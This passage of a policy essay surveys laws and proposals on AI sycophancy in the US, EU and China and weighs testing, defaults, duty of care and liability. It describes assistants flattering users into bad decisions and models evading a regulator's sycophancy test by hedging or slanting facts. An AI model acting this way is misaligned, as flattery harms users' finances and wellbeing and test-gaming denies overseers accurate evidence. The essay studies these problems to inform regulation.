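State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In December 2025, a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand better safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They complained of "sycophantic and delusional outputs" to users in general, whereas an earlier letter, described in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), dealt only with children. Inside Investigator reports that the coalition threatened civil and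 criminal prosecution in the December letter.

According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary (2025), the attorneys general called these outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that trick or pressure users, and cited state-law duties to warn of risks and not to market defective products. The letter is a warning and isn't legally binding, and courts may read those duties more narrowly. Its definition could also be hard to enforce. It describes a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", including by exploiting the people who evaluate it, so a prosecutor who relied on that wording would need evidence about training, which only the company has.

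The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Since people use ChatGPT for much more than that, general assistants may well fall under the law. But its requirements are narrow. An operator must make clear that the bot isn't human if a reasonable person could think otherwise, maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and by default remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't prevent a chatbot from always taking an adult user's side in quarrels with other people.

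The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* discusses New York's law alongside California's. Both laws address self-harm and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes Connecticut's SB 5 as another state law that restricts companion apps.

In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. An assistant that learned to agree because raters liked agreement may not count as "purposefully" manipulative, and most flattery does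 no significant harm. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that most chatbots otherwise face minimal obligations under the Act.

The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, would require companies to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The duty would apply to general chatbots open to minors as well as to companion apps. Consistently agreeable answers can make a bot feel like a friend even if it never claims to be one, so for minors the proposal comes closer to covering ordinary sycophancy than the American companion laws do. But Roeingh points out that it doesn't expressly address training, the source of much of this agreeableness.

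The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), it and the KIDS Act put "addictive design" into the operative text of EU legislation for the first time. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could in some cases fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). "Interface" usually refers to buttons and menus, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover the wording of an AI assistant's answer.

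A change to the definition of "transactional decision" may matter more. The proposal counts continuing to use a service as such a decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A regulator could then argue that flattery distorts a commercial decision when it keeps someone chatting, even if that person never buys anything. The argument wouldn't apply to an assistant supplied by an employer, because the proposal covers only dealings between businesses and consumers.

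China's rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. Five agencies, including the internet regulator, issued them, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions particular concern about minors and older adults. A companion app that flatters a lonely widower to keep him talking is therefore a natural target, but an assistant that overpraises a spreadsheet probably isn't, unless officials decide its friendly manner makes it anthropomorphic.

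### Five ways to deal with a bad investment

Suppose a user wants to put their entire savings of $50,000 into a small mining company that a friend recommended. The assistant calls this a bold move by someone who has clearly done the research. An honest assistant would warn against putting everything into one company.

A disclosure rule would make the company warn users that its assistant may agree too readily. The warning would cost little, but users soon stop reading a notice that appears in every conversation. In Carro's experiment, people who noticed that an assistant was agreeing with them often followed it anyway. A specific warning would be more useful, such as "this assistant recommends an investment 20% more often when you say you like it", but the company can supply that figure only if somebody has measured it.

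Mandatory testing would produce the figure. Before each release, the company would ask the model about the same investments while posing as an eager, a neutral and a doubtful user, and report how much the advice changed. Companies don't always run such tests voluntarily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former government technologists, points out that OpenAI had no deployment tests for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update, although its published rules for the model already prohibited sycophancy. Testing alone wouldn't stop the assistant from praising the mining shares, but regulators, journalists and rivals would learn how often such things happen.

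An honest default would change the reply itself, while letting users switch to a more supportive style. Whether this beats a strict rule with no switch depends on who uses the switch. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, thirty would each gain $7 a month from honesty but pick the agreeable assistant when offered both. Another thirty are each $3 a month better off with a supportive assistant, and the remaining forty choose honesty anyway. If the trouble of switching amounts to 50 cents a month, the totals compare as follows.

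| Rule | Monthly gain for the 100 users |
|---|---|
| Honesty for everyone, no switch | $120 |
| Honest default, and none of the mistaken users switch | $195 |
| Honest default, and half of the mistaken users switch | $82.50 |

The default does better than the strict rule if at least two-thirds of the mistaken users keep it. Most ChatGPT subscribers never used the menu for choosing a model, which is encouraging. But a user who wants to hear that the mining shares are a good idea has an unusually strong motive to look for the switch.

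The Digital Fairness Act's article on addictive features, which covers "certain AI interactions", would instead mostly require companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered making companies turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where users click through inconvenient settings and everyone ends up blaming the law.

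The same proposal sets no default for AI agents that make purchases. Users would have to choose at first use whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. A law could also make users choose between candid and supportive feedback at first use. They would then decide before they had a particular plan to defend, when people are more likely to choose candour.

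Under a duty of care, the company would have to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. American investment advisers already have a stricter duty to act in their clients' interests, which means finding out about a client's finances before recommending anything. An assistant could similarly ask about debts and other savings before giving an opinion. Courts and regulators can adapt such a duty as models change, so the law would not have to fix a definition in advance. But because the duty is vague, a cautious company might refuse to discuss investments at all. The user would then be left with the friend's tip, and others would lose useful advice.

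Liability applies after the user has lost the money. The user would have to prove that the assistant's praise caused the investment, which is unusually hard because a sycophantic assistant praises what people already wanted to do. American courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers responsible for bad information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. But an assistant that answers a user's question about their own savings differs from a book, and courts may treat it more like a product or an adviser.

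Even a clear right to sue may not deter a company if few injured users sue. Suppose agreeing with an eager investor earns the company an extra $2, and one such user in 50 invests because of the praise and loses $5,000. The expected harm is $100 per conversation. If one in ten of the injured users sued and won, the company would expect to pay $10 per conversation and would have reason to stop. If only one in 100 did, it would expect to pay $1 and could still profit. Minimum damages like California's make small claims more worthwhile, but they don't help users who never connect their loss with the assistant.

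Testing and an honest default look like the best combination for investments. Both apply before the user loses money, and neither requires proof of what one conversation caused. Liability is better kept for serious injuries, where victims or their families have reason to sue. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms.

### What would a regulator measure?

A regulator can test for sycophancy without deciding which investments are good. It can measure the gap

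G = P(endorses the investment | user is eager) − P(endorses the investment | user is neutral)

where each P is the share of test conversations in which the assistant endorses the plan. The facts about the investment are the same in both, so a large G means that the assistant is responding to the user's hopes. If it endorses 40% of investments for eager users and 30% for neutral ones, G is 10 percentage points. With 100 conversations of each kind, chance could move that result by about 13 points either way. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 4 points.

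As with ELEPHANT, an assistant could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, so the test also needs questions where the user is right. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a benchmark, SycEval, that separately counts how often a model gives in to a false objection and how often it accepts a valid one. Models gave in to false objections most often when users backed them with citations. A company's score would therefore depend heavily on how the testers phrased their questions.

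Besides preparing its model for the standard questions, a company could have it answer every question about money with "it depends", which would reduce G to zero without helping anyone. The model could also give a neutral verdict but slant the facts around it, which a rule against gushing praise would not catch. In political experiments that Iyer summarises, sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme mainly by supplying one-sided facts, while validation without facts made no clear difference.

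Memory creates another loophole, because after a month of conversations about mining shares, an assistant can tailor its answers to what the user hopes to hear, even if today's question sounds neutral. To detect this, testers would have to build long histories with the assistant before asking, which is slow and expensive. The Digital Fairness Act would ban conduct that undermines compliance with its new rules, which could help against deliberate evasion. But a regulator would struggle to show that a company had deliberately trained its model to evade the test, because ordinary training can produce the same result by accident.

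### Free speech and official truth

American courts haven't resolved whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech. In 2025, in a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the output of the companion app Character.AI as speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

If the answers count as speech, a rule about their content will be hard to defend. The Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals in 2012, and four justices compared the idea behind it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. Governments have more room to regulate false advertising, and probably personal advice too. In 1985 the Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter didn't have to register as an adviser, because every reader got the same advice. The assistant in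 the mining example tailors its answer to one person, so it looks more like the advisers the government may license.

The worry about official truth is also a practical one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values", and the regulator that enforces them also helped write the new rules on emotional dependence. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only "truth-seeking" language models, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts them. A future administration could use "truth-seeking" for nearly the opposite purpose. In Australia, critics of a plan to ban chatbots that seek "emotional intimacy" called it "Orwellian", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

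Rules on process avoid much of this problem. A law could require a company to test for sycophancy, set its own limit, publish the results and the limit, and name the person who approved any release that exceeded it. Officials would then check whether the company had done what it said, without having to judge whether an answer about abortion or a marriage was correct. The gap G suits this approach because it compares an assistant with itself. China has process rules too. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that measures issued in March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and require outside expert review of some projects that affect people's behaviour or emotions.

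Process rules also have weaknesses. A company that sets its own limit can set a lenient one, as the chemical companies in Responsible Care could. The rules can also be challenged on free-speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to speak on controversial subjects. A law that made companies publish a sycophancy score might be challenged for the same reason. A figure for how often an assistant changes its answer when the user's opinion changes would be easier to defend as a plain fact.

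Process rules could also cover what happens after a failure. The Georgetown technologists ask how OpenAI told users that the withdrawn update had given them answers that validated doubts or urged impulsive actions. Carmakers must write to owners when they recall a faulty part. A similar duty would have required OpenAI to tell users that it had withdrawn the update. People who had made a large decision with that version's encouragement might then have found out while they could still change their minds.
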